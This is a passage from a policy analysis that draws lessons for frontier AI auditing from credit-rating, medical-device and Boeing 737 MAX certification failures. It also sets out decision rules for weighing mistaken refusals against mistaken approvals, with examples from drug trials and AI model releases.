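Comparing two departments within one agency gives some idea of how much the bias mattered. The ratings department assessed new CDOs and the surveillance department monitored old ones, and they had different financial incentives. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) found that the ratings department made more favourable assumptions, and that the CDOs it treated most favourably were more likely to be downgraded later. If the ratings department had used the surveillance department's methods, about 20% of the CDOs would have had at least one triple-A layer that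 failed the agency's key criteria, but about 80% would still have passed. Stricter, more impartial analysts would have stopped some bad ratings, but most of the problem was probably in methods that both departments shared.

Staff knew about the commercial pressure. American securities regulators found an email in which an analyst complained that her agency's model missed "half" of a deal's risk, and added that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Former Moody's analysts later blamed the company's pursuit of market share for its poor ratings. By 2006 structured products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue, more than corporate bonds did. Investigators choose the worst emails from a great many, so emails like this one are better evidence that the pressure existed than of how often it changed a rating.

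Agencies were under pressure to give high ratings largely because the seller of a security chooses and pays the agency. A seller can ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous, which is known as rating shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis* found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if sellers had shopped for ratings. This evidence is only suggestive, because tranches with one rating may have differed in other ways. Agencies might also have loosened their standards to match their rivals'. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) calls this "catering" to distinguish it from shopping. In that case a second rating would give an investor little protection, because both agencies would have loosened their standards.

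Ratings can be sound even when the seller pays for them. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) built a mathematical model in which agencies paid by issuers generally publish informative ratings, because otherwise nobody would value them. But when rules such as bank capital requirements make a high rating valuable in itself, an agency in the model may stop gathering information and sell inflated ratings. This is most likely for complex securities. The model doesn't measure how often this happened, but it helps explain why the same agencies, paid in the same way, did much worse with CDOs than with corporate bonds.

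The credit ratings are only partly a case of people following the rules and getting the wrong answer. The agencies used models with poor assumptions, an error that can happen within the rules, but they also sometimes departed from the models in their customers' favour. Even those departures may have followed procedure, if the committees that made them had the authority to do so.

### Free speech, settlements and a failed reform

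When investors sued, the agencies argued that ratings were opinions, protected as free speech under the US Constitution like a newspaper's editorials. Some courts had accepted this argument before. One of the main tests after the crisis was a lawsuit over Cheyne Finance, an investment vehicle that Moody's and S&P had rated highly. S&P's lead analyst had written to a colleague that it was hard to explain the numbers "since there is no science behind it". The judge let investors argue that the ratings were misrepresentations rather than opinions, but suggested that ratings published to a wide audience might still be protected. The case settled for a reported $225 million. Partnoy, who advised the investors, thinks the free-speech argument remains an obstacle to future lawsuits.

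The US government sued S&P for fraud in February 2013 over its mortgage ratings from 2004 to 2007 (White, *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*). S&P settled with the Justice Department and 19 states in 2015 for $1.375 billion. It admitted no wrongdoing, but had to withdraw its claim that the government had sued in revenge for S&P's 2011 downgrade of US debt. In January 2017 Moody's settled similar charges for $864 million, also without admitting liability, and said it stood behind "the integrity of its ratings, methodologies and processes". Because both companies settled, no court decided whether they had cheated or honestly used bad methods.

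Congress also tried to take away the regulatory licence through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find substitutes. Bank regulators did this fairly thoroughly, and told banks to make their own checks and treat a rating as only one piece of evidence. But the Act didn't cover state or foreign rules, and it missed some federal laws, including those on loans for highways and water projects. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission even adopted a new rule that relied on ratings. Many pension funds, cities and universities also kept minimum ratings in their own investment policies, although no federal rule required them.

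The failure did no lasting damage to the agencies' business. Moody's shares rose by about 355% between the signing of Dodd-Frank and January 2017, while the S&P 500 rose by about 112%. Partnoy sees this as a sign that the licence survived, though it may also reflect how much companies borrowed while interest rates were low.

Another part of the Act would have made the agencies liable for what they wrote. Experts whose work appears in the prospectus a company publishes when it sells bonds to the public can be liable for false statements unless, after a reasonable investigation, they had reasonable grounds to believe them. Congress repealed the rating agencies' exemption from this rule, and the agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote their ratings. Sellers of asset-backed securities had to disclose ratings in the prospectus, so the refusal immediately caused them problems, and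 some companies said they could not raise money.

The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), backed down before the rating agencies did. On 22 July 2010, the day after the president signed the Act, SEC staff told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out. This permission was due to expire in January 2011, but the SEC extended it, so the agencies avoided the new liability and companies went on selling rated securities. The SEC feared that the market for asset-backed securities would stop working and was not prepared to risk that, so nobody found out whether the market would have shrunk or whether a more careful agency would have accepted liability and won the business.

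### What this means for AI auditors

The companies in the White House accord are supposed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. In both cases the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois law forbids fees that depend on the findings, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the developer. A developer could also discuss its models with three firms and hire the one that seems least worried. Because there are only a few frontier developers, losing one client could hurt an auditor badly.

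No American law currently makes an AI model's release depend on a clean audit, so a clean audit is not much of a licence. That should help keep audits honest, because a developer gains little from a report that nobody believes. But governments might later require a clean audit before they buy a model, or insurers before they cover it. A favourable report would then be worth money whether or not it was accurate, and if the rules also accepted any qualified auditor, developers would have much more reason to look for a lenient one. Partnoy presents credit ratings as a warning to policymakers considering handing regulatory work to private firms in other fields, because such reliance is very hard to undo.

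An honest auditor could also repeat the correlation mistake. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter to catch any that get through, and each safeguard fails against 10% of attacks. An attack disguised as fiction may get past both for the same reason. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both safeguards fail against 5.5% of attacks, rather than the 1% an auditor would calculate by assuming the failures were independent. Testing the safeguards separately can't measure this correlation, so the auditor has to attack the whole system at once. A second auditor is likely to miss the same problems if both rely on the same tests.

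Making auditors liable for careless work could counter the pressure from clients, but the agencies' refusal shows how this can fail. If the law requires an audit and only a handful of firms can audit a frontier model, those firms can threaten to stop working, and the government will have to choose between excusing them and delaying every developer. For liability to work, the government would need enough competent auditors, or another way to get audits done, before the law takes effect.

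## How did certified implants and aircraft prove dangerous?

European makers of medical devices, like companies that sell bonds, choose and pay the organisation that checks their products. The American aviation regulator goes further and lets some of the aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking. Both arrangements draw on expertise that governments lack. But the European system failed to stop the sale of breast implants filled with industrial silicone, and the American system certified an airliner model that had two crashes in five months.

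### How a product gets its CE mark

A maker puts the letters "CE" on a product to declare that it meets EU requirements. The maker of a low-risk medical device, such as an ordinary bandage, can usually declare this alone, but the maker of a riskier one first needs a certificate from a notified body.

The maker compiles a technical file describing the device's design, materials, manufacturing process and known risks, along with the evidence that it works. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body examines the design and audits the company's quality system, which covers how it buys materials, makes and tests the product, and handles complaints. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate. The maker then signs its declaration and adds the CE mark, and the notified body returns for periodic audits.

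The reasoning behind such an audit is that each product should be safe if the design is safe and the factory reliably makes that design, so an auditor doesn't have to test every implant, which would be slow and would destroy many of them. But the reasoning fails if the factory makes something other than what the file describes.

The EU AI Act uses the same structure. When it requires a notified body to assess an AI system, that body examines the developer's technical documentation and audits its quality system.

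### Silicone that was not in the file

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants, and its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial kind. Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts the fraud, which came to light in 2010. It is commonly estimated that about 300,000 women in some 65 countries had PIP implants.

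TÜV Rheinland had to examine the design and audit the quality system. Between 1998 and 2008, its auditors visited the factory eight times, always announcing the visit in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. In 2013, a French court sentenced him to four years in prison for fraud.

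A British expert review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a significant long-term risk to health. Many women had further surgery to remove the implants.

An auditor might have found the fraud without opening any implants. Suppose a factory sells 10,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs at least three tonnes of gel, so if its invoices show that it bought only one tonne of the approved kind, the factory must have used something else for the rest. A fraudster could forge the invoices, but the auditor could ask the supplier how much it had sold.

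### What a notified body owes to patients

PIP became insolvent, so its customers had little to gain from suing it under product-liability law, and many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. One was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), she sought €40,000 in compensation and a declaration that TÜV Rheinland would be liable for future losses. She argued that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the unapproved silicone.

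Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the device rules required of a notified body. The EU court answered that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through the manufacturer's business records. However, if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step needed to meet its obligations, including deciding whether the certificate could remain valid.

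An auditor who does not look at records or products is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look. The rule still makes some sense. Auditors can't treat every client as a suspected criminal, and a duty to check everything would have made audits much more expensive. But even an occasional surprise visit would have made PIP's fraud riskier, because staff would have had no time to hide anything.

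The court also held that notified bodies take part in certification to protect the end users of devices. This counted against the idea that they owe a duty only to the manufacturers who pay them. But the court left the conditions for liability to national law. Palmer and Campbell (2017) write in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that it "bats the question" back to the national courts.

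French and German courts had already disagreed over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held the company liable to French victims whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Every German court that had ruled on the PIP cases by then had rejected liability.

An appeal court overturned the Toulon judgment in 2015, but France's highest court revived the case in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case affecting about 2,700 women.

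In Germany, the Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In February 2020, however, the same court ruled in a health insurer's case that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients if it culpably breaches its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts.

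The two countries therefore moved closer on the law but still reached different results about the same auditor. The result in such cases depends largely on what counts as a warning sign. To avoid hindsight bias, a judge has to ask what a competent auditor would have noticed at the time.

### Stricter rules and missing devices

The EU adopted a much stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017, which took effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer they audit unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its products. The regulation also requires more clinical evidence for high-risk devices and closer supervision of notified bodies, all of which had to reapply for permission to operate.

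These changes fit what went wrong at PIP quite well, but they also created a backlog of applications. Makers needed new certificates even for devices that doctors had used safely for years. By October 2022, they had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, according to figures the European Commission collected from notified bodies. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

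The rules also seem to have driven some products off the market. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, a trade association, about half the companies that responded said they planned to withdraw some devices. Children's heart specialists warned that they were losing equipment designed for newborns. The effect would be greatest for rare products, because the cost of certification is spread over fewer sales. If a new certificate costs €500,000, a company that sells 100 of the devices a year has to add €1,000 to the price of each one to recover the cost over five years, compared with €1 if it sells 100,000 a year.

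The survey is weaker evidence than the queue, because manufacturers stood to gain from looser rules and some may have been planning to drop old products anyway. Nobody has a reliable count of patients harmed because a device was unavailable. Devices that makers withdraw to save money won't appear in a list of rejected applications, because nobody formally refused them.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Instead, notified bodies would review them periodically, according to risk. New "breakthrough" devices and devices for rare conditions would get a faster route. This seems a sensible response to the loss of specialised equipment, but it is less clear whether regulators can save manufacturers money without cutting the kind of surprise checks that PIP's auditors never made.

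### New software on a 1967 aircraft

The makers of the PIP implants lied about what they were selling. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more complicated case because Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the 13th model. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines in a different position, which affected its stability in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

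The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes both crashes. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS repeatedly. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another bad sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

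Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault and deal with it. Federal guidance was based on a response within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result "catastrophic". A single test can't establish how pilots usually react, but this one was a good reason to test more people, because a test pilot is unlikely to be much slower than an airline pilot who has never heard of the system.

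The assumption had some basis. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before the Lion Air crash, and the crew survived because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them which switches to use. But two pilots dealing with several alarms at once may not work this out without such help. The captain also didn't record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew didn't know about it.

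Boeing made MCAS more dangerous during development. In March 2016 its managers approved a redesign that gave the software more power to move the tail surface at low speed, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. If the FAA had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, and Southwest had 200 firm orders. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".

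Two crashes so close together were unlikely to be bad luck. Airliners around the world were having about one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and the MAX had made roughly 500,000 flights by March 2019. At a rate of one crash per 2.5 million flights, the expected number of crashes would be 0.2, and the chance of two or more would be about 2%. The shared cause makes luck even less plausible. After only one crash, the statistical evidence was much weaker, since the chance of at least one was about 18%, but by then investigators knew that MCAS was involved.

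In December 2018, before the second crash, the FAA estimated in a risk analysis that the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. As with Vioxx, the decision to wait after a specific danger appeared is harder to defend than the original approval.

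### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, and most other aviation authorities do the same. Under its current system, a manufacturer appoints employees as "authorised representatives", who check on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing's representatives know its aircraft better than most government engineers could, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

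The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA delegated more certification work to Boeing as the MAX project went on. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. An FAA office of about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, supervised roughly 1,500 Boeing representatives working on all the company's airliners.

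In a Boeing survey from the same month, 39% of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 80% of those had felt it more than once. Although 97% understood how to report pressure and 90% felt comfortable raising it with their managers, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A regulator can't assume it will hear about every problem when more than a quarter of the people acting for it fear trouble for speaking up.

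The FAA didn't hear about several important safety concerns. In 2015, one representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and bad sensor data, but colleagues discounted them. Both problems later contributed to the two crashes. At least four representatives also knew about the ten-second simulator result and did not pass it on.

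Under an older system, company engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf dealt directly with its specialists. The newer system put Boeing managers between them, partly to keep the specialists from getting too many questions. This saved time but made it easier for a concern to reach a manager without reaching the FAA.

The FAA asked a team of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities for an outside opinion. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) accepted that delegation could be safe with enough government involvement, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Nobody had presented the software to the FAA as one complete system. The information was scattered across many documents, some of which Boeing had not updated when the design changed.

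The team also examined the rule for modified aircraft, which requires a manufacturer to assess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and it worked for separate changes. But it did not adequately address the combined effects of many changes to an old design, or how pilots would cope with them. The 510(k) comparisons that American regulators use for medical devices have a similar weakness.

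### Weak rules and withheld information

After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that there had been "no process violation or non-compliance" in the development of MCAS. A draft FAA review agreed. The House committee's staff concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The Joint Authorities Technical Review said that as systems grow more complex, regulations are less likely to cover every situation, so compliance "does not necessarily ensure safety".

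Boeing did not have to give the FAA its ten-second simulator result, and the FAA's rules let the agency assess the MAX as a modified 737.

Other failures were breaches of the rules. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines. FAA safety rules did not require the warning, but it was part of the approved design, so Boeing had to deliver aircraft in which it worked. Nobody has shown that the missing warning caused either crash.

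In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about how MCAS worked; the group was responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022. A judge dismissed the criminal case against the company in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request, although he disagreed with the decision to drop it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

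The MAX may not have complied with all the rules. The international team questioned how Boeing and the FAA had applied several of them, including those on stall tests and the flight manual, and recommended that the FAA check whether the aircraft met them. The MAX is therefore not a clear example of a compliant aircraft that proved unsafe. The rules were also weak, and the FAA lacked information when it made its decision, partly because Boeing's staff had misled it.

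If the FAA had required Boeing to report every relevant test, the company would have had to disclose the simulator result, though a dishonest company might still have hidden it. To catch and deter dishonest companies, regulators need independent testing, protection for employees who speak up, and large penalties.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, after several other countries had done so, and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2022) lists three faults in MCAS: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the tail surface. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a high angle, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

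In December 2020, Congress changed the certification system by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company engineers who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The Act also restricts the FAA from delegating certification of critical new design features until the agency has reviewed them, and requires it to re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots react.

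These measures address most of the failures that the investigators found. But an expert panel that the Act created reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised management of its representatives had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, not removed them. The Act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for helping crews to deal with several alerts at once. When two later versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

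### Safety arguments and AI audits

Sometimes people treat completing a safety document as the goal, rather than establishing that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough to use, for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the Ministry of Defence accepted the work. Most people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Haddon-Cave recommended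 shorter documents that the people who operate the aircraft could understand and use. AI developers now write similar arguments, such as Anthropic's risk reports, and face the same temptation to start from the conclusion that a model is safe and collect reasons for it.

An outside auditor can challenge that conclusion, but only with enough access to check whether the argument is true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and the best current practice is at the lowest level.

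An AI auditor is therefore in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was at PIP. An auditor who read only what the developer supplied could easily miss that the developer had tested one version of a model and released another, or had left its worst test results out of the file. Some inexpensive checks would help, such as comparing the tested model with the one customers use, or interviewing staff without their managers present.

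Brundage and colleagues also want an auditor to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when an assumption stops being true. Under such a rule, Boeing's 2016 redesign of MCAS would have voided the earlier failure analysis. For AI, a new version of the model, a new tool or a serious incident could make a finding lapse.

The delay depends on how many auditors there are and how often developers change their models. When the EU made every device maker apply for a new certificate, the notified bodies that issue them couldn't keep up, and the EU had to postpone its deadline. Requiring a full audit after every model update would probably create a similar queue within weeks. The proposal is meant to avoid this by combining automatic monitoring of things that change quickly with occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes its safety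 decisions.

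## How should mistaken refusals be weighed against mistaken approvals?

A regulator that wants safe systems in use and dangerous ones kept out has to accept some mistaken refusals and some mistaken approvals, because it could be sure of avoiding either kind only by approving everything or refusing everything. How many of each to accept depends on how much damage each kind does.

### The break-even risk

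Suppose an assessor thinks there is a probability *p* that a system is harmful. Releasing a harmful system does harm *H*, releasing a harmless one brings benefit *B*, and refusing brings neither. Release is worthwhile on average when the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit:

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

Adding *p* × *B* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *H* gives the rule. The assessor should approve when

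*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The threshold is 10% if the harm would be nine times the benefit, and 1% if it would be 99 times the benefit.

With a threshold that strict, most of the systems an assessor refuses may be harmless. Suppose 100 systems each have a 2% chance of being harmful, and the harm from a harmful system would be 99 times the benefit *B* from a harmless one. Releasing them all would bring, on average, 98*B* in benefits and 198*B* in harm, so the assessor should refuse them all, even though about 98 are harmless. Later proof that one of them was harmless would not show that the refusal was mistaken, because a 2% risk was over the limit.

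*H* should include only the extra harm that a release would cause. If an attacker can already get the same help from another model, blocking this one prevents very little harm. Likewise, *B* should include only the improvement over what people would otherwise use. Nobody has good figures for either in frontier AI, so the formula is more useful for identifying disagreements than for settling them. Two people who agree that a model has a 3% chance of being harmful can still disagree about releasing it, because one thinks the harm would be ten times the benefit and the other thinks it would be a hundred times.

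### Waiting and releasing in stages

The basic rule assumes a single, final decision. But if a developer could withdraw a harmful model after it had done a tenth of the damage, a harm of 9*B* would shrink to 0.9*B*, and the threshold would rise from 10% to 53%. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

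When harm is permanent, it can be better to wait even if the system already passes. Take a system with a 5% chance of being harmful and a harm of 9*B*. Releasing it now brings an expected gain of 0.5*B*. Suppose three more months of tests would catch half of all harmful systems and never fail a harmless one, but the delay would cost a tenth of the benefit. The expected gain from waiting is then 0.63*B*. In general, waiting pays when

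*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *B*

where *q* is the chance that the tests catch a harmful system and *d* is the share of the benefit lost to the delay. If the tests would catch only 10% of harmful systems, it would be better to release this one now. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example to a patient who dies before a useful system arrives.

Staged release lets a developer collect evidence while some people already benefit. Suppose the chance of harm is 15%, which is too high for a full release, and the developer first offers the system to a tenth of its users. If this produces a tenth of the full harm or benefit and shows whether the system is harmful, the developer can then stop or continue. The expected gain is about 0.72*B*, compared with an expected loss of 0.5*B* from releasing the system to everyone at once.

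Giving access to a random tenth of users first works well for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It works badly when the harm is helping someone make a pathogen, because that tenth might include the one person who wants to make it. Choosing trusted users lowers that risk, but their behaviour reveals little about what malicious users would do.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

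*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) applies this kind of reasoning to drug trials. A useless drug sometimes looks effective by chance, and regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% risk that one will pass a trial. Lowering that limit would keep out more useless drugs, but also more drugs that work, unless the company enrolled more patients.

The researchers looked for the trial size and pass mark that would together do patients the least harm on average. Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same name sets out the method, which assumes that half of the drugs tested work. If a useless drug is approved, its side effects count as a harm of 0.07 per patient, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). If an effective drug is rejected, patients are left with their disease, and that harm is scored from American figures on death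 and disability. The method also includes harm during the trial, when some participants take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one.

| Disease | Severity | Best false-positive limit | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
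| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version instead gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. If the model is right, the usual 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

For pancreatic cancer, *B* is 0.71 and *H* is 0.07, so under the break-even formula a regulator should approve a drug unless the chance that it is useless exceeds 91%. For prostate cancer, the limit is about 42%. The limit is higher for pancreatic cancer because a patient who will probably die within months has little to lose by trying a drug that may not work.

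The exact limits are much less certain than the pattern. The model treats the harm of refusing an effective drug as the whole burden of the disease, as if the drug were a cure, yet it also assumes that effective drugs have only a small effect. If a drug relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the severity score would fall to 0.07. For a type of pneumonia with that severity and a similarly small number of patients, the working paper's limit is 4.5%, which is still looser than 2.5% but far below 28%. A looser limit might also encourage companies to test more doubtful drugs, and then fewer than half of the drugs tested would work.

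### The FDA's draft guidance

American regulators have begun to allow this sort of calculation. The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) covers trials that start from a "prior", a summary of what earlier evidence suggests about a drug, and update it with the new results. Such a trial might succeed if there is, say, a 98% probability that the drug's benefit exceeds a set minimum. The company and the FDA can also agree on a pass mark that minimises expected loss, counting the harm from both approving an ineffective drug and refusing an effective one.

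The FDA's draft guidance isn't binding, and the statistician Witold Więcek (2026) points out that it gives only one generic paragraph of advice on weighing the two errors. He doubts that a company could confidently build a trial around that advice. He still welcomes the change, as do his coauthors Gelman and van Zwet in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. The FDA no longer insists on a fixed false-positive rate when a trial uses substantial prior evidence, which they consider a major break with the past. RAPS reports that the drug industry's main American lobby group also praised the draft.

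Four other statisticians, Evans, Fleming, Janes and Dodd, worried that Bayesian methods could give up some benefits of randomisation, let companies choose favourable priors, and rely on assumptions that nobody can check. Gelman replies in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* that Bayesian analyses still make full use of randomisation. He accepts that a bad prior can produce a bad answer, and wants companies to disclose the prior and show how much it affects the result.

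One of Gelman's readers objected that a company with a drug to sell shouldn't choose the prior. Gelman answered that companies already choose much of a trial's design and should have to justify the prior too. The reader's worry seems reasonable after the credit-rating crisis, and AI developers have even more freedom than drug companies because they also choose the threshold.

### What nobody learns from a refusal

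An approved system builds up a record of complaints, accidents and successes, but a refused system has no users and so no such record. An investigator can't count the people it would have helped, and those people seldom know they missed out. For example, a woman whose cancer was missed has no reason to blame the regulator for blocking a scan-reading tool that would have caught it.

Developers know when a regulator has refused them, and large developers can contest the refusal. In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's new flu vaccine because the company had not compared it with high-dose vaccines in older adults. Gelman and colleagues note that the agency reversed this decision after a week. The reversal only got Moderna a review, so it doesn't show that the vaccine deserved approval.

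This difference in evidence can push officials towards caution. Suppose the harm from a bad system would be nine times the benefit from a good one, so officials should approve a system only if the chance that it's bad is below 10%. If the public blames an official for all of the harm but notices only a tenth of the lost benefit, a self-interested official would lower that limit to about 1.1%. The official would then refuse systems with a risk between 1.1% and 10%, although the public would be better off with them. The pressure doesn't always favour caution, since patients with Alzheimer's disease knew what they stood to lose if the FDA rejected Aduhelm.

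A company's assessors face the opposite incentive. If the company would receive a fifth of the benefit and bear a hundredth of the harm, its break-even point is about 69%. Boeing's managers had a similar reason to avoid simulator training for 737 MAX pilots. A company that cares about its reputation, or about strangers, will be more careful than this calculation implies, and some AI developers have held back models they could have sold.

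Researchers can sometimes recover part of the missing evidence. They can compare countries, as critics did when they measured the drug lag, or study what happens when a regulator blocks a system that people already use. They can also study how people use a similar system from another developer.

### OpenAI's delayed releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It published a small version first and larger ones over the next nine months. It watched how people used each version and asked outside partners to study the risks, but had no numerical threshold for releasing the next one. In August it said that misuse of the latest version could still change its plans.

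OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so releasing it added little danger. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and other developers had released larger models in the meantime.

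This suggests that the delay was unnecessary but doesn't prove it, because the public had been using only the weaker versions and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The delay also did fairly little harm. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

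In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody could take the weights back afterwards. The company trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that even this copy fell short of the "High" capability level in its safety framework. It released the model on 5 August. The tests gave OpenAI no reason to withhold the model, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake, because it was worth waiting a few weeks to check a release that couldn't be undone.

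### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Its president issued the order alone as an urgent measure, and the authority ratified it on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante objected, among other things, that OpenAI gave too little information to the people whose data it collected and had no adequate legal basis for training on that data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante was therefore applying privacy law, not comparing the chance of harm with the benefits.

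The Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to adopt measures. OpenAI added an opt-out form and a fuller privacy policy, among other changes, and Italians regained access on 28 April.

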